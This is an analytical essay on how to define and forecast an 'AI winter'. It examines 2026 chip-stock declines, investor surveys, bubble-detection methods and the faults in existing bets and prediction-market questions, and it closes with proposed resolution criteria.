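| 3 December | 10,002 | 31.7% |
| 4 December | 9,362 | 36.0% |

*Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the index fell by more than 10% in both October and November, the first time since 2008 that it had done so in two consecutive months. The same thing happened in 2000, 2002 and 2004. Nvidia's shares lost 25% in November, their worst month since April 2022. Even so, at the end of the first week of December the index was still up 32% for the year.

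At first the wider market fell much less than chip stocks, with the S&P 500 down 1.6% between 6 and 19 October and the SOX down 14.4%, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). So investors were turning against chips in particular, which makes the fall more informative about AI than a general crash would be.

A 20% rule would have given two signals in five months. The index lost 20.6% in July, which left it more than 20% below its record. By 6 October it had recovered to within 10% of the record, which could have made the July signal look like a false alarm, but it then fell again.

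Some of the movement in share prices had little to do with demand for AI. In November Nvidia replaced its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and then reinstated him. Chip shares soared on the reinstatement and lost most of the gain the next day (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw*).

The choice of index also matters. Broadcom, another large maker of AI chips, lost less than 1% in November. An exchange-traded fund with 17% of its money in Nvidia therefore did worse that month than one with 6%, although both track chip companies. In October the first fund had done better.

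### What fund managers told Bank of America

Bank of America surveys professional investors every month. In November 2026, a record net 38% thought companies were overinvesting, and 52% expected one of the largest AI infrastructure companies to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months (John 2026, *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*, Reuters). The net share holding more technology stock than their benchmark dropped from 37% to 12%. Only 16% wanted companies to spend more, the lowest share since May 2020, and the largest group, 38%, thought a credit crisis was most likely to start in the AI infrastructure companies' bonds (*Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026)).

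These answers came too late to predict the fall in share prices. The SOX dropped 12.25% on 5 November, and *美银全球基金经理调查* (2026), published on the Chinese site Eastmoney, reports that the bank collected the answers between 6 and 12 November. The managers may have been reacting to prices that forecasters could already see.

Managers had expressed the same concern in earlier surveys. In November 2025 a net 20% said companies were overinvesting, the first such majority since August 2005 (Fortune, 2025). The share rose to a record 35% in early 2026 (Bloomberg's *BofA Survey Shows Investor Worry Over Capex Race At Record High*, 2026). Chip shares then climbed until June. The share of managers who named an AI bubble as the biggest risk to markets fell from 45% in November 2025 (FI Desk's *Investor Demand*) to 34% in November 2026 (Kommersant's *Bank of America*, 2026). Investors who had acted on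 the November 2025 survey would have missed a doubling of the chip index and then avoided a fall that still left it well above its November 2025 level.

Fund managers' holdings of technology stock have been no more reliable as a warning about AI. In November 2018 managers cut those holdings to the lowest level since February 2009, according to Bloomberg's *Investors With $513 Billion Cut Tech Allocations to 2009 Low*. In February 2022 they held less, relative to their benchmarks, than at any time since August 2006 (FA Magazine, 2022). Technology shares fell for the rest of 2022, mostly because interest rates were rising, but ChatGPT came out that November and the largest AI boom so far began.

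The bank also treats a low level of cash in managers' portfolios as a warning. According to a summary on iTiger, this signal has appeared 20 times since 2002, and shares fell within one to three months each time. If that is right, the signal is useful to a trader, but it doesn't indicate whether AI investment will be lower two years later.

The forecast of a spending cut can at least be scored, because six months from the survey is mid-May 2027. But it isn't well specified, because read literally, it would also count a cut caused by late suppliers, like Microsoft's.

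### Cahn's and Marcus's readings

Measures of current activity looked excellent in the same months, as cloud companies' spending and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising. Marvell, which makes networking chips for data centres, lost 26% of its market value in November, yet its revenue for the three months to the end of October was up 52%. Investors were also still willing to buy AI shares at the right price. Anthropic raised about $81 billion on 19 November in the largest public offering on record, the Associated Press reported. The next day, the SOX closed 42.5% below its peak.

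None of this disproves the warning, because a leading indicator is supposed to fall while everything else still looks good. But two well-known commentators drew different conclusions.

David Cahn, who invests in young AI companies, thinks shares fell because investors had realised the building boom was unsustainable, and that the fall is "probably just the beginning". But he says the technology is improving faster than stock-market investors have noticed. His examples from the previous six months include advances in chip design, circuit-board design and battery research. He considers these the real leading indicators, and says investors like him see such evidence six months to a year before stock-market investors do.

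Cahn also explains how a fall in share prices could spread. When money grew scarce in 2022, software companies survived by cutting staff. AI startups employ few people and spend almost everything on computing, so they can't cut costs and wait. They will have to raise money at lower valuations or go bankrupt. Many venture funds have already spent their 2026 budgets, so few may be able to rescue them.

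Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks the business is failing. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he argued that every company has used similar techniques and data, so none has a lasting advantage, and competition pushes prices down while costs rise. He cited a report that one family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop. Three days later, in *Game over, man?* (2026), he wrote that the bubble seemed to have popped and that Oracle's shares had dropped about 61% since he called its deal with OpenAI "peak bubble" in September 2025. He expected Nvidia, which had financed many AI companies, to stop doing so.

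News from OpenAI in early December supported Marcus. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Ehsan cites, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its internal target. But its revenue could have stalled because customers had moved to its rivals.

Marcus first warned in August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud, 34 months before chip shares peaked. He made his call on Oracle nine months before the peak. Cahn calls market timing "impossible to understand" and admits he may be too early again. He also has a financial stake in the claim that AI applications are thriving.

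Marcus and Cahn disagree less than their tone suggests. Both expect less spending on data centres, so they might well take the same side of a bet on capital expenditure. Their main disagreement is over whether AI products can earn enough to cover their costs. Marcus allows that the models may be improving but doubts that they will improve quickly enough to justify trillions of dollars. Cahn thinks the useful applications will outlast the investors who overpaid for infrastructure. Truthdig's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (2026) takes a third view, welcoming the plunge as "a good beginning".

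### A statistical test for bubbles

The economists Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published a test in 2015 that looks for bubbles in prices alone. Normally a share price behaves roughly like a random walk, in which the next change doesn't depend on the current level. In a bubble, prices rise because people expect them to rise, so the higher the price gets, the larger the gains become. The test fits

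y(t) − y(t − 1) = a + b × y(t − 1) + noise,

where y is usually the price divided by a measure of what the shares earn. The full version also includes recent changes in y. If b is zero, the series is a random walk. If b is reliably above zero, growth is explosive.

A single fit over a long period would miss a bubble that inflated and burst in the middle, so the test works in three steps.

1. For each month, fit the equation to every period that ends in that month and is longer than some minimum.
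2. Keep the largest ratio of b to its standard error.
3. Date the start of a bubble to the first month in which that ratio exceeds a critical value, found by simulating random walks, and the end to the month in which it drops back below.

Each month's result uses only data up to that month, so the test can run in real time and later data don't change earlier results. When Phillips, Shi and Yu applied it to American shares from 1871 to 2010, it identified the booms before the crashes of 1929 and 1987. It dated the dot-com bubble from November 1995, more than four years before share prices peaked in March 2000, to August 2001, 17 months after the peak. It also flagged the mid-1950s, but no comparable crash followed.

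Detecting a bubble is therefore different from predicting when it will burst. For AI shares, it is also unclear what to divide the price by. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026. If its share price had doubled too, the price alone might look explosive even though the ratio of price to revenue hadn't changed. But revenue that depends on a spending boom may be part of the bubble, in which case dividing by it would hide the bubble.

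### How far ahead a bust can be seen

*Toward a new AI winter?* approaches the problem from the other direction and models how a boom destroys itself. For a single product, supply x, demand y and investment z change as follows:

change in x = bz − dx

change in y = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy

change in z = αxy − cz

Investment creates supply, which satisfies demand and uses it up. Sales attract more investment, at a rate set by α, and demand then recovers towards a ceiling, u. The market settles down if α is below a critical value, but above that value it swings between boom and bust forever, even without an outside shock.

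The full model links several technologies in a network, where demand for one raises the limit on demand for those connected to it. If investment or this spillover is strong enough, the cycles become irregular, each boom tends to be larger than the last, and demand eventually collapses to zero. Networks with a few dominant hubs become unstable sooner, which is a concern for the AI industry because it depends heavily on Nvidia.

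The irregular cycles are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. The paper estimates the growth rate, called the Lyapunov exponent, at about 0.001 per unit of model time. A small error in measuring demand would therefore double every

ln 2 / 0.001 ≈ 690 time units.

With the paper's parameter values, the single-product version takes roughly 450 time units per cycle when cycles first appear. The network's cycles are less regular, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an error takes about one and a half cycles to double. With chaos on that scale, a well-informed observer could still forecast the next bust, but not the fifth from now.

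The bigger obstacle is that nobody knows the parameters. At the same investment rate, the network settles down when the spillover rate is 0.001 but becomes chaotic when it is 0.005. The paper's values are meant to illustrate typical behaviour and aren't calibrated to any real industry, and its time units don't correspond to months or years. The paper therefore gives no date for a bust and does not claim that one is inevitable.

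In the paper's single-product cycle, demand peaks about a quarter of a cycle before investment, which suggests watching demand for an early warning. But according to the paper, demand is the only one of the three variables that cannot be observed directly. AI developers' revenue is probably the closest substitute, so two flat months at OpenAI are more relevant than a bad day for chip shares, though two months is very little data.

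### Using early indicators in a forecast

Early indicators don't belong in the resolution criteria for an AI winter. A question that resolved "yes" when the SOX closed 40% below its peak would have resolved by 20 November 2026, during record spending. With a threshold of 35%, the condition held on 30 November, failed on 3 December and held again the next day. Requiring several early indicators to worsen together would help less than it seems to, because share prices, surveys and debt costs all react to the same news, as they did in 2022.

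In a forecast, an imperfect indicator is still useful. The size of the update depends on how much more often the signal appears before winters than at other times:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the signal if a winter is coming / chance of the signal if not)

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a winter within three years at 10%. She thinks a fall of a third in chip shares would come before 90% of winters, and would also occur in 30% of three-year periods without one. Seeing such a fall would therefore triple her odds of a winter from 1:9 to 1:3, raising the probability from 10% to 25%. The 90% and 30% are guesses, but the calculation shows that a winter can remain unlikely even after a signal that precedes most winters.

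A change of that size can still matter, because it takes the probability past the 20% at which the government in the earlier example should start funding research. The government could act as soon as chip shares fell, while a bet on the same winter would stay open until the spending figures were published.

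## Bets and forecasting questions already written

Forecasters have been writing questions about an AI winter, or a narrower "crash" or "burst bubble", since at least 2018, and some have bet thousands of dollars under the terms they wrote. Their questions show which definitions of a downturn cause problems in practice.

### An index and a head count

An early Metaculus question, *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"* (Anthony, 2018), asked forecasters in June 2018 to predict the value of a composite index at the end of 2021. Seventy-nine people took part, and forecasting closed a year before that date. The community forecast was −0.632, and the question resolved at −0.5 in February 2022.

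The forecasters were therefore 0.132 too low, but the headline doesn't give the index's scale, so the error could be small or large. It also omits the index's components and formula, and doesn't show whether a negative number means colder or warmer. Private AI investment reached a peak in 2021 that it did not pass until 2024, so if a negative value was meant to indicate a winter, the index wrongly indicated one near the top of a boom.

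A single number would hide differences between its components, even from someone who knew the formula. An average of −0.5 could reflect a broad decline, with two components both at −0.5, or a collapse in one and growth in the other, with components at −1.5 and +0.5.

In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson used a much simpler measure, the number of employees at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. According to Bayesian Investor's *Another AI Winter?* (2019), he predicted, roughly, that this number would fall by 20% within a year. Metaculus turned the prediction into a question. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the post, *Another AI Winter*, one reader objected that DeepMind might close an applied department such as healthcare, because the co-founder who led that work was leaving for Google. The reader thought this could cut staff by 20% without revealing much about AI. Another reader replied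 that a retreat from applied work was just what a winter would look like, so the two could have agreed on the head count and still disagreed about whether it showed a winter.

Bayesian Investor also made a forecast that allowed for this problem. Over the next five years or so, it gave a 10% chance of a clear "yes" to whether AI as a whole would decline, a 40% chance of a clear "no" and a 50% chance of an ambiguous answer. The probability of "yes" in a real contract would then depend heavily on how the contract treats ambiguity:

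- If ambiguous cases resolve "no", the probability is 10%.
- If they void the contract, it is 10 / (10 + 40) = 20% among the contracts that pay out.
- If an arbiter decides half of them each way, it is 10 + 25 = 35%.

Forecasters have also done badly on numerical questions about AI in general. In *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, compared 16 results with the forecasts made a quarter of the way through each question. Only two results, both counts of research papers, fell inside the middle half of the predicted range, where about eight should have. If the questions were independent and the ranges well judged, two or fewer would fall there about 0.2% of the time.

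Some of the surprises had little to do with AI progress. Bitcoin mining drove up the price of graphics chips, which pushed one result far outside expectations. On another question, a system met the technical specification, but nobody submitted the work to a journal, which the criteria also required. Other questions went unresolved. One person who had written many of the overdue questions told Dillon that he would resolve up to 40 of them within weeks, but 18 months later he had not.

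### The bet between Remmelt and Abramovitch

In May 2025 two people put larger sums on a crash. As Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, explain, Remmelt pays $5,000 if the AI market does not crash by the end of 2026, and Marcus Abramovitch pays $25,000 if it does. A crash requires at least two of three conditions:

- OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
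- Anthropic's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

This bet does well on the two-person test. It names companies, amounts and dates, and a footnote covers the possibility that Nvidia renames its data-centre category. The two men agreed to use Nvidia's own reports for its revenue, and company statements or credible reporting for the other companies.

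Remmelt breaks even if the chance of a crash is $5,000 / $30,000, or 16.7%. He first estimated the chance at about 25%, which gave him an expected gain of $2,500. Abramovitch estimated it at about 4%, which gave him an expected gain of $3,800, and thought that if he lost, it would probably be because of something unusual, such as fraud at one of the companies. Eleven days later, Remmelt lowered his estimate to 12.5%, which gave him an expected loss of $1,250.

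Before there were any criteria, Remmelt had guessed a 40% chance of a crash that year, but he said he would lower that figure once the crash had to show up in specific measures. He made his first public offer in *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*. He would pay $3,125 if there was no crash and receive $25,000 if there was one. Those odds are actually 1:8, which gives a break-even probability of 11.1% rather than the 12.5% he intended.

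A reader pointed Remmelt to a Metaculus question on an AI "bust or winter". He noticed that its forecast was far from his 12.5%, but that its criteria were much stricter than his. The gap didn't prove that he and the Metaculus forecasters disagreed about AI, since the same person can give a mild crash a 40% chance and a severe one 5% without contradiction.

The bet's main weakness is that it does not test what the two men disagreed about. Remmelt expected a crash by 2029, most plausibly in investment, and thought that subscription revenue "could end up being mostly maintained". A commenter, emre kaplan, asked how this fitted with criteria that required the AI companies' revenue to fall by at least half. Remmelt replied that the criteria were a compromise. He had also asked for high odds, which made it harder to insist on less demanding conditions. If investors had pulled out in 2026 while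 customers kept paying, he would have lost the bet even though his forecast was correct.

### How the thresholds went stale

Fixed dollar amounts made the bet easy to check, but AI revenue soon exceeded them. The 2026 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic below come from a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. Nvidia's is the quarterly figure given earlier.

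| Condition | Threshold | Revenue in 2026 | Fall needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, per year | $1.6 billion | $25 billion, annualised, February | 94% |
| Anthropic, per year | $400 million | $14 billion, annualised, February | 97% |
| Nvidia data centres, per quarter | $8.5 billion | $107.6 billion, August to October | 92% |

In January 2025, four months before the bet, Anthropic's revenue was $1 billion a year, and a 60% fall would have taken it to the threshold. Revenue was growing fast, so by May a larger fall was needed. By February 2026, it could have fallen to the threshold only if the industry had nearly disappeared.

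Yearly totals made the problem worse, because a later collapse can't erase revenue already earned. OpenAI ended 2025 with annualised revenue of $20 billion, a rate that would take it past $1.6 billion in 29 days. Anthropic, at $9 billion, would pass $400 million in 16 days. Both had also cleared their thresholds for 2025. The two-of-three rule meant that Nvidia's condition alone could not count as a crash, so the bet was effectively over by the end of January 2026, eleven months before its deadline. Remmelt would still have lost if OpenAI and Anthropic had both gone bankrupt that February. The commenter said that even a solar storm that knocked out all electronics would not have changed the result. Abramovitch agreed and said he had asked Remmelt for payment.

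Using a percentage fall from the highest earlier quarter would have kept the bet relevant as revenue grew, because the threshold would have risen too. OpenAI's $25 billion a year is about $6.3 billion a quarter, so a 50% fall would have meant a quarter at about $3.1 billion. The 50% drawdown in *The Prospect of an AI Winter* also adjusts for growth, but it applies to investment. OpenAI does not publish quarterly accounts, however, so the two men would have needed to agree on which leaks and announcements to trust.

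By June 2026, Metaculus had a question on whether the annualised revenue of the top two AI labs would exceed $1 trillion in 2030. That threshold is 500 times the bet's two revenue thresholds combined. The nine people who had answered gave it a 70% chance. The question is about growth rather than a crash, but two of its features are worth copying. It uses 2026 dollars to adjust for inflation, and the "top two" can change if another company overtakes OpenAI or Anthropic.

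### The investment criteria they rejected

Remmelt and Abramovitch chose revenue only after failing to agree on a measure of investment. Their comments record why each candidate failed.

Remmelt preferred to measure venture capital activity in AI and machine learning, using the PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor, with a threshold of 30%, apparently as a share of all venture deals. Abramovitch didn't want one large funding round at a company such as SpaceX or Stripe to dominate the figures. If AI startups raise $40 billion out of a total of $100 billion, their share is 40%. If SpaceX then raises $40 billion, their share falls to 29%, below the threshold, although they have raised as much as before.

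The two also considered using a valuation of Anthropic below $30 billion as a criterion. Remmelt worried that Anthropic's executives would refuse to sell shares at a lower price unless they had to, much as homeowners hold on to a house in a downturn, so the last published valuation would stay high through a crash. A threshold for the amount that OpenAI or Anthropic raised in its next round could be met without a crash, because a healthy company might choose to raise a small extra sum.

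Abramovitch suggested measuring the share of AI companies among the startups that the investor Y Combinator accepts into its programme. He thought its staff would notice a change early and react fast. Remmelt expected them to be the last to give up on AI, because he saw Y Combinator as the centre of the hype. Y Combinator was also already choosing companies for summer 2025, too early for its choices to reflect a later crash.

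They also disagreed about whether the cause of a fall should matter. Abramovitch wanted to exclude falls caused by interest rates, tariffs or the wider market. In the discussion of Remmelt's first offer, a commenter proposed comparing AI's fall with the fall elsewhere. Remmelt did not want that adjustment, because he planned to give his winnings to people organising against weakened AI companies, and the companies would be weaker whatever had caused the crash. An investor who wants to know whether AI itself has failed would need the comparison.

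### Polymarket's six events

On 19 November 2025 Polymarket opened a market that relies mostly on share prices. Under the rules of Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?*, the answer is "yes" once at least three of these events have occurred:

1. Nvidia's shares close 50% below their all-time high.
2. SOXX, an exchange-traded fund of chip shares, closes 40% below its all-time high.
3. OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
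4. Another company acquires OpenAI.
5. The rental price of an H100 chip stays at or below $1.00 an hour for five consecutive days, on an index from the data company Silicon Data.
6. The shares of TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista or Super Micro close 50% below their all-time high.

Any one of the five suppliers can satisfy the last event. Accrue's *AI Industry Downturn by December 31, 2025?* shows that the version of the market that ended in December 2025 resolved "no". In the version for the end of 2026, "yes" stood at 12% on 23 August, before the autumn fall in chip shares.

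That price is a rough guide at best, because one determined bettor could have moved it. In late July it had risen 5.4 points in a day, to 22%, on about $2,500 of trading, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. People had traded $2.9 million in total, but Accrue's *AI bubble burst by...?* shows only about $14,000 available to trade against in June.

Three events out of six would not necessarily show that a downturn had spread widely, because events 1, 2 and 6 are all falls in the shares of companies that sell chips and related hardware. Bad news about data-centre spending would lower these shares together, so a crash in chip shares could produce a "yes" on its own, even if every AI developer stayed in business and every data centre stayed full.

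Event 6 had also happened before the market opened. Super Micro, a server maker, had its highest close, about $119 adjusted for a later share split, in March 2024. In mid-November 2025 its shares cost less than $40, about two thirds below the peak. Unless the rules count only new falls, traders needed two more events rather than three.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each event has a 10% chance of occurring.

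| Assumption | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|
| All six events are independent | 1.6% |
| Event 6 has already happened, and the other five are independent | 8.1% |
| Event 6 has already happened, and events 1 and 2 always occur together | 12.5% |

The last row adds a 10% chance that Nvidia and the chip fund fall together to a chance of about 2.5% (90% × 2.8%) that they don't but two of the remaining three events occur. The overlap and the head start make "yes" about eight times as likely, even though no single event is more likely than before.

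On 20 November 2026, the main index of chip shares closed 42.5% below its record. If SOXX fell as far, event 2 occurred that day, and if Super Micro had not recovered, one more event would have made three. By 4 December the index had recovered to 36% below its record. The rules don't specify whether an event still counts after prices recover, or whether three events must hold at once.

The acquisition of OpenAI need not be a sign of a downturn, since a richer company might buy it at a record price because AI is doing well. But a struggling laboratory may also find a buyer before it goes bankrupt. Requiring a sale price at least 50% below OpenAI's last valuation would count that kind of sale and exclude one at a record price.

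The rental condition measures something closer to demand for AI, but its threshold was far below the market price. *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals*, by Armani (2026), reports that the H100's rental price rose from about $1.70 an hour in March 2026 to about $2.75 in August. It would have had to fall 64% from the August price to reach the $1.00 threshold. Rents can also fall without any loss of demand, as they did in 2023 and 2024. The choice of index matters too, since Polymarket's other rental-price contracts use a rival index from a company called Ornn.

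The list names five suppliers but leaves out the companies whose shares fell most in July 2026, so it can miss a crash in a supplier it doesn't name. South Korea's main share index fell 33% that month, led by the memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung. In a note, the trading firm Jane Street put the falls in the largest memory and chip stocks at around 50%. Armani found hardly any sign of strain in the trading of Nvidia's shares on the platform he studied.

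Traders could also reasonably read the market's time window in three ways. The answer is supposed to be "yes" if the industry suffers a downturn "by the specified date", but the three events must occur "within 90 days of this market's specified timeframe".

| Reading | When the events must occur |
|---|---|
| In the last 90 days before the deadline | 2 October to 31 December 2026 |
| Up to 90 days after the deadline as well | Until 31 March 2027 |
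| Within 90 days of one another | Any 90-day period before the deadline |

Three events in April 2026 would have been enough for a "yes" under the third reading but not under the first. If the third event came in February 2027, only the second reading would give a "yes", and that reading contradicts the deadline. Writing out two dates in the question would have prevented this ambiguity.

Traders have shown little interest in betting on whether AI spending pays off. Across Polymarket and Kalshi, Armani counted $124,000 of trading in contracts on Nvidia's data-centre revenue and profit margin and on Broadcom's AI revenue. Contracts on AI companies' valuations had attracted $230 million, almost 2,000 times as much.

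### Letting newspapers decide

Some writers, instead of listing events, ask whether journalists call something a crash. On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* resolves "yes" only if at least three major financial news outlets call a sustained downturn an "AI bubble burst", an "AI crash" or something equivalent, and attribute it mainly to the AI sector. In addition, either three major AI companies' shares must stay at least 30% below their peak for three months, or venture funding and valuations in AI must fall for two quarters in a row. Traders gave "yes" a 39% chance in April 2026.

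The newspaper condition would probably have prevented a false alarm in 2022 and 2023, when private AI investment fell but few people spoke of a crash.

One trader was nervous about betting "no", fearing that a few prominent outlets might report another scare like the one in January 2025 as the bubble popping. That month, a cheap, capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek frightened investors, and Nvidia lost 17% of its value in a day. The creator confirmed in February 2026 that one of the numerical conditions also had to hold, which would exclude a one-day fall.

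But the venture capital condition has no minimum depth. If AI funding and valuations fell by 1% in two successive quarters, three exaggerated articles would be enough to resolve the question as "yes". The fall might not be real, because deals reported late make the newest quarter's figures look too low at first.

The wording about journalists is also vague, since it doesn't specify whether an opinion column, an analyst's remark in a news story, or "AI rout" in a headline counts. Large newspapers publish so many articles about AI shares that someone could probably find three to support either side.

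The usual words for an event can also change while a market is open. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, describes Polymarket's bets on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. When he first wore a formal jacket, most news organisations declined to call it a suit, and the market resolved "no". Over the next few months he wore similar clothes, and journalists started calling them suits. The people settling the later bets could follow the first ruling or the newspapers, and they changed their answer several times before choosing "no". Something similar could happen with AI if reporters called a fall a "correction" in 2027 and "the AI crash" in 2028, after the Manifold question had closed.

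Attribution is even harder to define precisely. Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?* resolves "yes" after either a sustained fall of at least 20% in the "Magnificent Seven", a group of large technology companies that includes Apple and Tesla, or a 15% fall in the Nasdaq-100 share index that major financial media blame on an AI bubble. A crash with an unrelated cause counts only if the media tie it to AI. In March 2026, with "yes" at 25%, one trading account bought "yes" partly because of conflict with Iran and rising tariffs. It argued that journalists would probably blame an AI bubble for any large fall, whatever the cause.

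The Magnificent Seven part doesn't depend on journalists, but it doesn't specify how to combine the companies. If they were weighted equally and the other six stayed flat, a 50% fall in Nvidia's shares would lower the group's value by only 7%. The phrase "during any consecutive 3-month period" could mean either that the fall must happen within three months or that it must last for three months.

### Waiting for hindsight

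*Will the current AI bubble burst before the next midterm elections*, a March 2025 proposal on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site, defines a burst as a fall of 30% or more in "relevant equities such as Nvidia, Anthropic, etc." It adds that the burst may not be clear for 6 to 12 months but will be unmistakable afterwards.

Anthropic did not sell shares to the public until 19 November 2026, sixteen days after the elections, so it had no daily share price that could fall by 30% during the period in question. The "etc." leaves each reader to choose the other companies.

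If the proposal is right about the delay, nobody should settle the question before November 2027. That is a reasonable wait, since the American recession committee takes about seven months on average to announce a peak. But the proposal doesn't explain how a judge should use the extra time. The chip-share index peaked in June 2026. Four days before the elections it was 27% below that peak, and on 20 November it was 42.5% below. Someone who dates the burst from the peak could answer "yes", while someone who dates it from when the fall reached 30% might answer "no". More time would not help them agree. Hindsight can also fail to produce a consensus, since people still dispute the 1970s winter half a century later.

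A commenter on Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop by X date* suggested a more exact way to use later data. The bubble would count as popped if AI shares fell 40% from a peak and did not recover more than half of the loss within a year. The chip index fell from 14,635 to 8,409, so its halfway point is 11,522. If that was the low, a close above 11,522 before 20 November 2027 would mean that the bubble had not popped. This rule excludes a brief panic, and anyone can apply it, but the answer arrives a year after the fall.

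In the same discussion, the commenter objected to changing bad criteria once people had bet, and preferred to cancel the market and start another. The creator agreed that this was probably best. In Manifold's *Are we currently in an AI economic*, the creator instead reserves the right to extend the deadline until the matter is "sufficiently settled". This avoids forcing a bad answer, but without a final date, traders can't know when they will get their money back, and the creator can influence the result by choosing when to resolve the market.

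### Resolution councils

When no published figure can settle a question, its writer can appoint a resolution council, a small panel that studies the evidence and gives its best judgement. This could suit a broad question about an AI winter, where someone has to weigh investment against capabilities, but the difficulty then lies in choosing the judges instead of writing the criteria.

Platforms already depend on judgement when their rules don't settle a question. At Kalshi, according to Astral Codex Ten, a staff member decides whether an event meets the criteria. Polymarket leaves disputes to people who own a cryptocurrency called UMA. Holders stake it on an answer, and the losing side forfeits some of it to the winners. Voters therefore have a reason to choose the answer they expect others to choose, which is usually the true one because it is the easiest for strangers to agree on.

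The system failed in March 2025, when traders who had bet that Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States pushed for a "yes" vote while Polymarket's employees were out of the office. With two minutes left in the vote, an employee recommended "no". It was too late for voters to switch, so Polymarket changed its recommendation to match them, and "yes" won with 99%. A council whose members have no money in the market would have less reason to push for a particular answer.

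The column's other cases show that naming a source does not remove the need for judgement. One Polymarket contract relied on the Institute for the Study of War's maps to determine whether Russia had captured a Ukrainian town. Just before the deadline, the map briefly showed a false Russian advance, and the market resolved "yes". The Institute later called the change unapproved and dismissed an employee. A question about an AI winter that relies on one small organisation's web page could be manipulated in the same way, and a council could refuse to accept the page.

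Most disputes are less dramatic, and they are few compared with the thousands of markets the two platforms resolve every month. The columnist thinks platforms already work very hard on their wording, but that "you just can't specify every possible state of the world beforehand". One remedy he mentions is to have language models write out pages of unlikely cases in advance.

A larger council should be more reliable. If each member independently has an 80% chance of reaching the verdict that informed observers will later accept, a three-member council deciding by majority vote gets it right 90% of the time and a five-member council 94%. Real members would read the same newspapers and know the same people, so they would often make the same mistakes, and adding members would help less than this.

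Manifold's *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* relies on the judgment of its creator alone, who warns that the resolution will be subjective. A "yes" requires significant action intended to pause AI development and an apparent pause in capabilities of at least 12 months. Traders put the chance at 24%. The creator would have to judge people's intentions and whether progress had stopped or was continuing in unreleased models. A council with access to the companies might be able to tell, but bettors would have to accept a verdict based on evidence they couldn't check.

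A council's terms need as much care as a numerical threshold. They should name the members and their replacements, exclude anyone with a stake in the answer, and set a deadline for the council to publish its reasons. They should also define "AI winter", because otherwise the members could disagree about whether a fall in investment is enough, just as two bettors would.

### Faults and fixes

| Fault | Where it occurs | Fix |
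|---|---|---|
| The result is a number with no obvious meaning | Anthony's winter index | State the formula and the value that counts as a winter, and publish each component |
| Growth makes a fixed threshold irrelevant | Remmelt and Abramovitch's revenue conditions | Use a percentage fall from the highest earlier quarter |
| The criteria miss the point in dispute | The same bet, which tests revenue when the argument was about investment | Write a separate question for each |
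| Several conditions measure one thing | Polymarket's three share-price events | Group related events and count each group once |
| A condition is true at the start | Super Micro's shares in the same market | Check every condition on opening day and count only new falls |
| An event can be good news | The acquisition of OpenAI in the same market | Require a price well below the last valuation |
| The window has several readings | The 90-day clause in the same market | Write the first and last dates, and specify whether the events must overlap |
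| Any fall counts, however small | Venture funding in Manifold's question on 2028 | Set a minimum percentage and name the data source |
| Journalists' choice of words decides the answer | Both Manifold questions that rely on the media | List the outlets and phrases, exclude opinion columns, and require a measured fall as well |
| The group of companies is vague | RAND Forecasting Initiative's "relevant equities" | List the shares and their weights |
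| The answer becomes clear only later | The same proposal | Set one date for the event and a later one for the verdict |
| Nobody resolves the question | Overdue Metaculus questions | Name a resolver, a deputy and a deadline |

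## Candidate definitions tested on past episodes

The four definitions below are new proposals, based partly on recession dating and meant to avoid the faults of earlier bets. One concerns investment, one concerns progress, one requires both to fall, and one lets a panel decide.

### The four definitions

The investment definition uses three series: capital expenditure by the largest cloud companies, Nvidia's data-centre revenue from all its other customers, and private investment in AI companies. Excluding Nvidia's sales to the cloud companies avoids counting the same chips twice. Each series is the total over the latest four quarters, adjusted for general inflation.

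A winter has occurred once that total has been at least 30% below its previous peak for two consecutive quarters in at least two of the three series. It starts in the quarter after the later of the two peaks and ends at the later of the two troughs. A low counts as a trough once the total has risen 10% above it.

The progress definition uses the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, which is counted in doublings. B(t) is the best score any public model has reached by date t.

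recent pace = [B(t) − B(t − 18 months)] / 1.5

earlier pace = [B(t − 18 months) − B(t − 42 months)] / 2

A winter has occurred if the recent pace is less than half the earlier pace on both measures. It starts at the beginning of the 18 months and ends when the pace over the latest six months is at least half the earlier pace again. Unlike a fixed number of points, this comparison still works if Epoch AI stretches its whole scale, because both paces change by the same factor. The measures come from different organisations, but they are only partly independent because both rely heavily on programming tasks.

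The combined definition requires a winter of investment and a winter of progress that start no more than two years apart. The combined winter lasts as long as the two overlap, so if they never overlap, it has no dates.

Under the panel definition, five named people with no financial stake in AI judge each calendar year 18 months after it ends. Each member scores the downturn from 0 to 2 on three criteria.

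| Score | Depth | Diffusion | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Less than 20% | One company, agency or branch of AI | Less than six months |
| 1 | 20% to 50% | Most of investment or most of research | Six months to three years |
| 2 | More than 50% | Investment and progress together | More than three years |

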